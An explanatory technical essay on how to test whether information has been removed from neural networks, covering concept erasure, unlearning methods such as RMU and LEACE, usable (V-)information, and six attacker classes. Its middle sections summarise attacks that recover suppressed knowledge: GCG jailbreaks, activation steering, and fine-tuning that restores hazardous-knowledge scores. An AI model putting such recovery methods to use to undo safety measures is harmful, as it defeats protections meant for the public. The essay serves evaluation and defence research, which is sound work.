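# Ranking tests of information removal by the strength of the attacker, from linear probes to access to the weights

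## What does it mean to remove information from a model, and who might try to get it back?

Information removal in machine learning means changing a neural network, or the numbers it computes, so that nobody can recover a chosen piece of information. The information might be the gender of the person a text describes, the wording of a novel, or a laboratory technique for making a virus more dangerous. People may want it removed for reasons of fairness, privacy or copyright, or to prevent misuse. A network contains no list of the facts it has learned, so a tester has to check for the information by attacking the network to try to recover it. The stronger the attack, the more its failure counts as evidence that the information is gone.

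### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network processes its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers, in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a large table of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in those tables are the network's weights, which are set by training. A program compares the network's output with the desired one, computes a loss (a single number for how wrong the output was) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such updates, training ends and the weights are fixed. The vector that a layer computes for a particular input is called an activation, or hidden state, and it still changes with every input.

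A language model takes text as input, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation for every token. LLaMA2-7B, which is often used in unlearning experiments, has 32 layers and about seven billion weights. After the last layer, another table of weights turns the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token according to those scores.

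Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights, usually with far less data and at a small fraction of the original cost. Companies use it to turn a general model into a customer-service assistant, for example, but someone can also use it to undo a safeguard.

### Concept erasure and unlearning

Researchers in two traditions, which grew out of different problems, claim to remove information from models. One tradition, concept erasure, changes a model's activations so that no one can predict a chosen attribute from them. The usual example is gender. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, turns text into vectors that other programs take as input, and a program for sorting job applications could pick up an applicant's gender from these vectors even if its designers had left that field out. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a formula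 that changes each vector as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the attribute. (A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant, and decides based on the result.) They also deleted information about parts of speech from every layer of a language model to see how much the model relied on it.

The "attacker" in this tradition is often software, such as a downstream hiring program or the later layers of the same network. Belrose and colleagues therefore state their guarantee relative to a family of classifiers. The vectors guard the attribute if no classifier in the family can use them to predict it better than a constant guess would. Vectors that pass this test may fail it if the family is enlarged.

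Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specific knowledge or a specific capability. The developer starts with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should perform as well as before. The cleanest method is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and rules it out for large models because it is too expensive. It gives the example of two people who request deletion under European privacy law 31 days apart. The operator has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot handle both with a single retraining. Practical methods are approximate. They adjust the existing weights and aim to make the model behave as the retrained one would have.

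That target suits some requests better than others. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, contrast a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article with a former president, and ask what it could mean to forget a president whom so many documents mention. Hazardous knowledge is even harder to define, because the developer wants to remove a whole field but has only a sample of documents about it. Even leaving out every harmful document may not be enough, because harmless data can support a harmful task, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

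### Suppression

Researchers in both traditions have to account for suppression, in which information is hidden from one kind of test but can still be recovered by another. If a chatbot declines to talk about somebody, its answers alone don't show whether it has lost the facts or still has them and has learned to decline.

One way to look further is to use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations without changing the network. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes that write out whole answers from the activations of a single layer. In one case, after unlearning a set of BBC news articles, LLaMA2-7B was asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model's output was 2004, but a probe on layer 28, three layers before the end, produced the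 correct answer, 2005. A single correct year may have been a lucky guess, but the case illustrates how an answer might remain inside a network that no longer gives it.

### Six classes of attacker

An attacker class is the set of all attacks available to someone with a stated kind of access and stated resources (the attack budget). A model that resists the one attack a tester tried may still fail against a better attack from the same class. To claim that information has been removed is therefore to claim that a given attacker class, with a given budget, cannot recover it.

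| Attacker class | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | Unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, with labelled examples | Nothing in the network; only a linear predictor outside it | Labelled examples, layers tried |
| Nonlinear probe | Activations, with labelled examples | Nothing in the network; only a more flexible predictor outside it | Labelled examples, size of the probe, training time |
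| Plain prompting | Output text, sometimes the token scores | The question, in ordinary language | Queries, answers sampled per query |
| Jailbreak | Outputs; in some attacks also the weights, to search for a prompt | The prompt, including strings no person would write | Queries, search steps |
| Access to activations | Activations at every layer, and outputs | Activations, while the network is running | Examples, optimisation steps, trials of layers and settings |
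| Fine-tuning | Everything | The weights | Examples, updates, compute, trials of settings |

Probes and attacks in the table's "access to activations" class both read the network's internal activations, but attacks in that class also change them. Someone using a probe copies the activations out and does all further computation elsewhere, so the network's later layers play no part. The simplest way to change activations is steering, in which the attacker adds a chosen vector to the activations at some layer and lets the remaining layers run, so any answer comes from the network's own output.

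When a probe recovers a fact, a predictor of that type could read it from the activations, though the network's later layers may have been unable to turn it into words. If steering recovers the fact, the rest of the network could still use the information it had, and something earlier in the network was blocking the answer.

Which of these attacks a person can mount depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Through a commercial interface (an API), customers send prompts and receive text, perhaps with token scores. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API, but they keep the weights and can run an unlearning step after the customer has finished. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. Weight access means having the model's parameters and being free to run, inspect and modify them, which makes every attack in the table possible. *Open Technical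 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds pruning (deleting selected weights) and direct editing of stored facts to what a person with this access can do. That person can also easily switch off any content filter shipped with the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The budget column matters as much as the access columns, but its entries have no common unit. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question in one test and fine-tuned for 75 steps in another, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. Even for fine-tuning alone, Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and human effort as rival measures. They also observe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. This is almost obvious for hazardous knowledge, since an attacker with a good textbook and enough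 computing power could teach the subject to a model that had never been trained on it. The claim that a model resists fine-tuning is therefore false of every model unless it specifies an amount of fine-tuning.

### The usual benchmarks

Four sets of questions and texts recur throughout this literature.

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the questions cover knowledge adjacent to the real hazards so that the set could be public.
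- TOFU uses 200 fictitious authors whom Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tune a model on all 200 and then set it to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them; because the authors exist nowhere else, a model that never saw those few is an exact standard of comparison.
- MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model still reproduces the text, answers questions about it or betrays that it trained on it, and three further criteria cover the developer's side: general usefulness, large deletion requests and repeated ones.
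- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 tasks, in subjects from the humanities to the hard sciences. Unlearning researchers use it to check that a method has not damaged everything else.

None of these specifies what the attacker can do. A tester can ask a model the WMDP questions directly, train a probe on half of them, or ask them again after fine-tuning the model, and a chance-level score of 25% means something different in each case.

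### One method under four tests

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, fine-tunes three neighbouring layers so that the activation *h*(*t*) for each token *t* of hazardous text moves towards *c*·*u*, where *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a constant. This makes the activations hard for later layers to process. The loss is the average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over hazardous text plus α times the average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over ordinary Wikipedia text, where *h*₀ is the activation in the original model. The second term protects the model's other abilities, and α sets how strongly it does so.

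RMU works well when the model is tested with plain questions. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, it cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer, using half the questions for training and half for testing, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also tried a jailbreak called GCG on a larger model, Yi-34B. GCG searches for a string of apparently meaningless tokens that makes the model comply when added to a question. It jailbroke the original model in under 50 steps, but against the RMU version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This result is encouraging but limited, because the jailbreak was tested on just two questions.

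Li and colleagues inferred from the probe results that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. But they worried because the method had changed only three layers, and wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". For a fourth test, they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. This restored the model's performance on the cybersecurity questions.

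Some of the regained score may come from knowledge that the fine-tuning text itself supplied, and checking this requires separate controls. Even so, the sentence "RMU removed the hazardous knowledge" is too vague to summarize these results. A company that serves the model through an API has decent evidence that people typing questions can't retrieve the knowledge. For a company about to publish the weights, the relevant test is the fourth, which the model failed. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed RMU for closed models and that it was not meant to withstand fine-tuning after unlearning.

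If the six classes could be ranked by strength, a developer could run the strongest attack it could manage, and a pass would cover everything weaker. Part of the order seems clear. The family of nonlinear probes includes every linear one, so the best nonlinear probe does at least as well as the best linear probe. Other parts are harder to see. A linear probe reads the activations directly but can compute almost nothing with them, while a person typing questions sees only text but has the whole network computing the reply. Ranking these two attackers requires a measure of how much each can extract. One candidate is usable information, or V-information, which counts only what a stated set of prediction functions can get from an input. Can this measure, or any other, put all six tests in order?

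## How can the strength of a removal claim be defined relative to an attacker?

Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, is how much one quantity reveals about another. It is defined using entropy, H(Y), the average surprise at learning the value of an uncertain quantity Y. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a biased coin has less. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X lowers the entropy of Y. When it is zero, X and Y are independent, and Rosati and colleagues point out that no decoder can beat a guess based only on how common each value of Y is. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) bases its ideal of erasure on the same independence, and also requires the altered vectors to keep as much other information as possible.

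Zero mutual information is the strongest possible removal claim about a fixed set of activations, but a value above zero is a poor guide to what a real attacker can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans. If the cipher is RSA and the public key is known, the encrypted text carries exactly as much Shannon information as the plain text, yet a reader who lacks the private key learns almost nothing from it. An eraser that encrypted every activation this way and destroyed the private key would therefore have removed nothing by Shannon's measure.

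Cryptographers settled on limiting the adversary's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard example, a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. How random the sequence is depends on the observer. Anyone who has the seed can predict every digit, but without it, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the seed's length) can tell the sequence from true randomness more than negligibly better than chance.

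### Prediction with a limited set of functions

V-information applies the same restriction to the measurement of information. The definition that Xu and colleagues give has four parts.

The first is the predictive family V, the set of prediction functions that the observer may use. A function f in V takes either a value x of X or a blank input, written ∅, and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. The probability it returns for y, given input x, is written f[x](y). For a linear probe, V contains every linear classifier, with its scores converted into probabilities.

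V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any function in V ever outputs some distribution P, then V must also contain a function that outputs P for every input, including a blank one. This means the attacker can always ignore its input. Most classifiers meet the condition, because setting the input weights to zero makes the output constant. A network whose first layer is frozen may not. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that a frozen layer can mix two inputs so thoroughly that later layers cannot ignore one and use the other. Xu and colleagues prove that without optional ignorance the measure can be negative, and can be positive even when X and Y are independent.

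The third part is a pair of entropies, each defined as the lowest expected loss within the family:

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here E is the average over the data, and "inf" is the lowest value that functions in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The loss −log₂ charges nothing for giving the true answer a probability of 1, one bit for a probability of ½ and three bits for ⅛. The second quantity is the conditional V-entropy. V-information is the difference between the two:

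I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information is the number of bits by which access to X improves the observer's best prediction of Y. Given optional ignorance, it is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of Y.

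The definition concerns the best function in V, which may be quite different from the one a system uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have one bit of V-information relative to the same family, although one classifies without error and the other is wrong half the time. A chatbot that suppresses a fact resembles the second system. The definition also omits the number of labelled examples an attacker would need to find the best predictor, and Hewitt and colleagues stress that V-information does not measure how efficiently the mapping can be learned. It therefore covers one part of an attacker's strength, the functions the attacker can compute, and leaves out the effort of finding the right one.

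V-information can also violate the data processing inequality, the rule in Shannon's theory that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. For example, if X is encrypted text, t is the decryption algorithm and V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, then I_V(t(X)→Y) is greater than I_V(X→Y), which is close to zero. Xu and colleagues count this as a merit because it explains why deep networks are useful, since each layer can put information into a form that simpler functions can read. But it is a warning for anyone claiming to have removed information, because a weak probe may extract nothing from one layer and a great deal from the next, once the computation in between has put the information into a form the probe can read.

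### Two signs and their product

The answer can depend completely on the family, as a small example shows. Let X consist of two independent fair signs, A and B, each +1 or −1, and let the attribute to be hidden be their product, Z = AB. Of the four equally likely cases, Z is +1 in the two where A and B match and −1 in the two where they differ.

Suppose V is the set of logistic predictors, which compute a score s = w₁A + w₂B + c and convert it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that Z is +1. The score is c + w₁ + w₂ at (+1, +1) and c − w₁ − w₂ at (−1, −1), so its average over the two points where Z = +1 is c. Its average over the two points where Z = −1 is also c. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss is at least as large as it would be with the constant score c. The best constant score gives a probability of ½ and a loss of one bit, the same as without any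 input. Linear predictors therefore get exactly 0 bits from X.

If the predictor can also use the product, its score can be s = kAB. As k grows, the probability given to the right answer approaches 1 at all four points and the loss approaches zero, so this family of predictors recovers 1 bit, which is all the information in Z. The same activations therefore support the claim that a linear attacker can recover nothing, but refute that claim for an attacker who can multiply two numbers.

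A linear rule can do better than guessing even when V-information is zero. For example, the rule that answers +1 only when A + B is greater than 1 is right at three of the four points, an accuracy of 75%, against 50% for a constant guess. Logistic predictors cannot make use of this rule because the loss penalises their confident mistakes too heavily. But if the attacker first records the rule's yes-or-no output and then fits a new predictor to that output alone, this thresholding step raises the usable information from zero to about 0.31 bits.

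Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied this kind of leak in classifiers built on top of erased vectors. In their main example, as with the two signs, four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, and opposite quadrants share a label. Linear predictors cannot recover the label. But a four-class linear classifier can identify each point's quadrant, which determines the label, so its predictions reveal the erased attribute completely. Earlier work had assumed that a later linear layer, such as the output layer of a language model, could not recover linearly erased information. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that this assumption fails because picking the highest-scoring class is not a linear operation.

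They also proved a reassuring result for downstream classifiers with only two classes, provided that the original vectors withstand a modified family of linear predictors that output just two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. The two-sign example does not meet this condition, so its 0.31-bit leak does not contradict the proof.

### When a larger family makes a stronger claim

Intuitively, surviving an attack by a larger family should be the stronger result. This holds only under a condition. Suppose that a family U contains every function in V and some others. The lowest loss over a larger set cannot be higher, so H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X), and likewise H_U(Y|∅) ≤ H_V(Y|∅). Xu and colleagues prove these two inequalities and call the property monotonicity, but V-information is the difference between the two terms, and both have moved down:

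I_U − I_V = [H_V(Y|X) − H_U(Y|X)] − [H_V(Y|∅) − H_U(Y|∅)]

Enlarging a family of functions keeps or increases its V-information exactly when the added functions lower the loss with the input at least as much as they lower the loss without it.

A smaller family of predictors can have higher V-information than a larger one. Let Y be a fair coin flip whose result X fully determines, and let V be a family that can output only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Without the input, V can do no better than assign 0.9 to one side and be wrong half the time, for an average log loss of ½(0.152) + ½(3.322) = 1.737 bits. With the input, it always assigns 0.9 to the correct side, and its loss is 0.152 bits. The V-information is the difference, about 1.585 bits. The unrestricted family, which contains V, gets only Shannon's value of 1 bit. V's value is higher because its predictions without the input are so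 poor.

The same fault can reverse the result of a removal test. Suppose X now matches the coin only 60% of the time. V's average loss is 1.420 bits when it follows X and 1.737 bits without the input, so the measured V-information is 0.317 bits. Adding the constant prediction of ½ to the family lowers the loss without the input to 1 bit. The loss with the input also falls to 1 bit, because ignoring X is now the best policy. The V-information therefore drops to zero, even though the attacker has gained an option. The true Shannon information is about 0.03 bits.

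Keeping the no-input term fixed solves this problem. If both families can output the true label frequencies, each has a no-input entropy of H(Y), so only the conditional term can change, and I_V ≤ I_U ≤ I(X;Y). Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* when they argue that a tester who has tried the larger family need not try the smaller. Xu and colleagues note that classifiers ending in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, have the required no-input entropy.

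Ordinary probes therefore satisfy the condition. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can reproduce any linear score s with two units, since s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). With enough units, the network family contains the linear one, so a bound on what the networks can extract also applies to linear probes. Attackers that report only a few fixed confidence levels, like the 0.9-or-0.1 predictor, can violate the condition more easily. If neither of two families contains the other, passing a test against one implies nothing in general about the other.

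### How little information counts as removed?

The information about Z in the representation X is removed relative to V, up to ε, if I_V(X→Z) ≤ ε. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness almost the same way, but with a strict inequality. LEACE aims at linear guardedness, the case where V is linear and ε is zero.

The choice of ε can change the verdict. If Z is a balanced yes-or-no attribute and the attacker is equally unsure about every record, 0.01 bits corresponds to guessing right about 56% of the time, and 0.1 bits to about 68%. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses thresholds on V-information to test datasets for shortcuts, normally with ε = 0.01. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave a small language model 0.649 bits, and a list of offensive words alone gave it 0.563. The difference of 0.086 bits means that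 the text contained useful information beyond those words if ε is 0.01, but not if ε is 0.1.

V-information is also an average over records. An average of 0.01 bits could mean that every record leaks a trace, or that one record in a hundred gives its attribute away entirely and the rest give away nothing. Someone whose record is the hundredth would not call the information removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for single cases, pointwise V-information:

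PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

In this formula, g is the best predictor without the input and g′ is the best predictor with it. The average of PVI over all cases is the V-information. PVI can be negative for a single case, when the input misleads the predictor, so the average can be low even if a few people are badly exposed. It would be better for a privacy claim to include the largest values as well.

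For unlearning, zero may be the wrong target altogether. Rosati and colleagues estimated V-information in BERT-Tiny, a very small version of BERT, using logistic predictors on its last encoder layer. After training on a target task the model had 0.66 bits of usable information about the labels and an accuracy of 91.7%. After they scrubbed the task from the weights, accuracy fell to 53.4%, close to chance, but 0.17 bits remained. That looks like a failure until one compares it with a randomly initialised network, which had 0.20 bits without learning anything. Random layers presumably pass on enough of the text for a logistic predictor to find some pattern. A threshold of 0.01 bits would have convicted a network that never knew the task. (None of this restrains an attacker who fine-tunes the weights, which V-information at release does not take into account.)

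### Estimating the measure from data

The definition refers to averages over a whole population, and testers have only samples. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose that log-probabilities in the family always lie between −B and B, and let Î_V be the estimate from N examples, with the best function for those examples in each term. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

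R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures roughly how well its functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to N examples. A family that can fit noise will find patterns in a sample that do not exist in the population. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times the data. A richer family supports a stronger claim but has a larger R_N, so it needs more examples for the same precision.

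A formal certificate would need a very large number of examples because of the second term alone. Suppose no prediction assigns less than 1% to any outcome, which makes B about 4.6 in natural logarithms, and the tester wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.36 bits. Reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 13 million examples, without accounting for the richness of the family. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller. Still, a report of "under 0.01 bits" from a few thousand examples rests more on the tester's experience with such estimates than on this theorem.

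Removal is harder to measure against an unrestricted attacker, because Shannon information is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues show that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true amount of information.

In practice, testers train a predictor on one part of the data and measure its loss on another. This avoids counting memorised noise as information, but it biases the result in favour of a removal claim. A trained predictor's expected loss is at least as high as that of the best predictor in its family, so poor training makes the estimate of V-information too low. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass through the data, their estimates had reached their lowest point,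 although accuracy on held-out examples had slipped only slightly, because the models assigned less probability to right answers before they began to give wrong ones. Training is not guaranteed to find the best function in a very large family, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, which uses V-information to measure how far the wording of online shop listings determines an AI agent's choices.

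A probe that succeeds on held-out data is good evidence that usable information is present, but a failed probe shows only that this predictor, trained this way, did not find it. How well a failure supports the claim that no predictor in the same family could find it depends on how thoroughly the tester searched.

### Features that leaked to other networks

Xu and colleagues used methods for learning fair representations to test how far protection against one family carries over to others. In these methods, an encoder turns a person's record into a vector, and a second network, the adversary, tries to predict a sensitive attribute from that vector. If the adversary ends in a softmax, its no-input entropy is fixed, so training the encoder to maximise the adversary's lowest achievable loss minimises V-information for the adversary's family.

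They used three families of attackers. One predicted the attribute by a vote of the training examples, weighted by each example's distance from the new vector. The other two were neural networks with two and three layers. They trained features against each family in turn, then tested all of the features against every family. The data came from three collections common in fairness research: Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute; German, a credit dataset, with age; and Heritage, a health dataset, with 18 combinations of age and gender.

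The features generally resisted the family of attackers they had been trained against and leaked the attribute to the others. In one case, Xu and colleagues trained features against the distance-weighted vote, and the groups looked evenly spread when plotted, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For a given attacker, the features trained against it were usually, but not always, the ones that leaked least.

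Three families are a small sample, and imperfect adversarial training may account for some of the leakage. Still, the result goes in the direction one would expect from the definition. The distance-weighted vote neither contains the neural networks nor belongs to their family, so a low value against the vote placed no limit on what a network could extract. Developers who cite their own adversary's failure as proof of fairness are making a claim about only one family.

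*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that nonlinear predictors still recover attributes after linear erasure, and calls nonlinear erasure a largely open problem. The word "nonlinear" covers many possible attackers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an eraser that defends against functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class built from a chosen measure of similarity between points. The eraser reduces the dependence that these functions can detect between the vectors and the unwanted attribute, while preserving dependence on a task of interest. These functions are far more flexible than a linear probe, but Obliviator's developers still have to choose which family of functions to defend against.

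### What the attacker already knows

So far the attacker has started with only the label frequencies. A real attacker may know more, and the useful question is then how much the activations add. Hewitt and colleagues show that it can mislead to probe the activations and a baseline, such as the identity of each word, separately and subtract the baseline's score. Suppose that a representation encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Ambiguity is fairly rare, so the representation alone scores worse than the baseline and the difference is negative, even though the representation supplies exactly what the baseline lacks.

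Their alternative is conditional V-information. For a baseline B and a representation R,

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

The tester trains one probe on the baseline joined to the representation and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, then compares their losses. Because both probes have the baseline, the comparison measures only what the representation adds to it. With a suitable extension of optional ignorance, the result cannot be negative.

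Hewitt and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers above its initial word vectors. When they simply subtracted the word vectors' score at predicting parts of speech from a layer's score, the layer's advantage fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12, which suggested that the network was discarding the information. When the probe also received the word vectors, the advantage was 0.226 bits at layer 4 and 0.219 at layer 12. The upper layers had mostly lost information that the word vectors already contained. Judging an eraser by subtraction could therefore credit it with removing information that any attacker with the original text would have anyway.

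The two signs show the opposite danger. Suppose an attacker already knows A and a company publishes B. Neither sign alone predicts the product, so subtraction gives zero. Conditional on A, however, B provides a full bit of information about the product to a predictor that can multiply. A linear probe on the two values side by side would still measure zero. A test that conditions on what the attacker knows therefore still needs a family of predictors that can combine that knowledge with the activations.

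He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe a practical case. Hospitals may share the vectors that a vision model computes from chest X-rays, instead of the images, so that others can train programs to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment that the recipient doesn't need to know about. Tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube well. Its AUC is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those with a tube, minus the share among those without. If those shares were 80% and 20%, the AUC would be 0.8.

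They applied LEACE to the vectors and attacked the result. The attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor might miss this leakage, because the attack did worse overall than the diagnosis alone, which could be taken as proof that the vectors disclosed nothing extra. Similar leakage persisted after LEACE in all four vision models tested on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. The gap between the two kinds of audit grew with the strength of the association.

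He and colleagues also proved that no eraser can pass both audits in general. If a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute are associated, vectors that keep any linear signal for the task cannot hide the attribute from linear predictors both across the whole population and within each answer to the task. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis. With it, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost under ordinary LEACE, but the vectors still contain whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the chest tube. A hospital therefore has to decide whether the attacker already knows the diagnosis before it can define what removing information about the chest tube means.

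## What does passing a probe test establish, linear or nonlinear?

An exact condition determines when all linear probes fail, and a formula can alter the activations to meet it. All nonlinear predictors fail only if the activations are statistically independent of the target information, which nobody can confirm from a finite sample.

### Equal averages

Let X be the activation and Z the attribute. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss function the attacker uses. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to each of the following statements:

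- The average activation is the same in every class of Z.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with membership of every class.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

Suppose Z is a yes-or-no attribute and both classes have the same average activation. Because the score is linear, a class's average score is the score of its average activation, so both classes also have the same average score. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss in each class is at least the loss at that average score. A constant guess of that score would therefore do at least as well as the linear predictor.

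For the converse, code Z as 0 or 1, let p be the share of ones, and start from the constant guess that assigns everybody the probability p. If the attacker now moves the weights slightly away from zero, the log loss changes at a rate of −Cov(X, Z) per unit of weight, and

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the two classes. If those averages differ, some small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

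The third statement applies to average scores but not to decisions. In the earlier example, where Z is the product of two fair signs A and B, the class averages are equal, yet a linear rule with a threshold guesses Z correctly 75% of the time.

### The LEACE formula

Equalising the class averages is easy, since replacing every activation with zeros would do it. LEACE does it with the smallest mean squared change that any affine map (a linear map plus a constant) can manage:

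r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- μ is the average activation.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
- The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists, so W⁺ reverses the whitening.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data vary together with the attribute. In symbols, these are the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ holds the covariance of each entry of X with each class.

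The formula centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result. For a yes-or-no attribute and an invertible Σ it simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ = m₁ − m₀. Apart from scale and a constant, the fraction is the least-squares prediction of Z from x. Each activation therefore slides along the line that joins the class averages, and it slides further the more it looks like a typical member of one class.

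Suppose activations have two entries, each with mean zero, with variances 4 and 2 and a covariance of 2, and the class averages differ by 2 in the first entry only. Setting the first entry to zero would guard the attribute, with a mean squared change of 4. The LEACE formula instead gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂), which replaces the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second and reduces the mean squared change to 2.

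To hide 18 parts of speech in a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. INLP, an older method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction that classifier used. It removed 360 dimensions, and linear classifiers could still do better than guessing the most common class.

*LEACE* also reports a test on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. After erasure, logistic regression could no longer recover gender from BERT's activations, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the profession classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the altered activations raised accuracy by less than one point but brought the gap back up to 0.158. The result of the gender test was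 the same with either classifier, so passing it did not establish how fair the downstream classifier would be.

### Fitting data and new data

The proof assumes that the averages and covariances are known exactly. In practice, the developer estimates them from a sample, and the guarantee is exact only on that sample. He and colleagues point out that in a common audit, where the auditor trains and scores a logistic probe on the same data the developer used to fit LEACE, the AUC is 0.5 by construction. This result confirms that the developer applied the formula correctly, but it doesn't show whether the erasure works on new records.

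They also estimate the leakage that remains on new data. After whitening, the squared distance between the true class averages is still about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where d is the number of entries in the activation and n is the size of the fitting sample. This applies when the original difference is large compared with the estimation error, and it does not depend on how large. If the classes are Gaussian, an attacker who knew the leftover direction would reach an AUC of

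Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 entries and 10,000 balanced examples that is about 0.65, and with a million examples it is 0.52. A real attacker has to estimate the direction too and will do worse, so these figures are rough upper limits.

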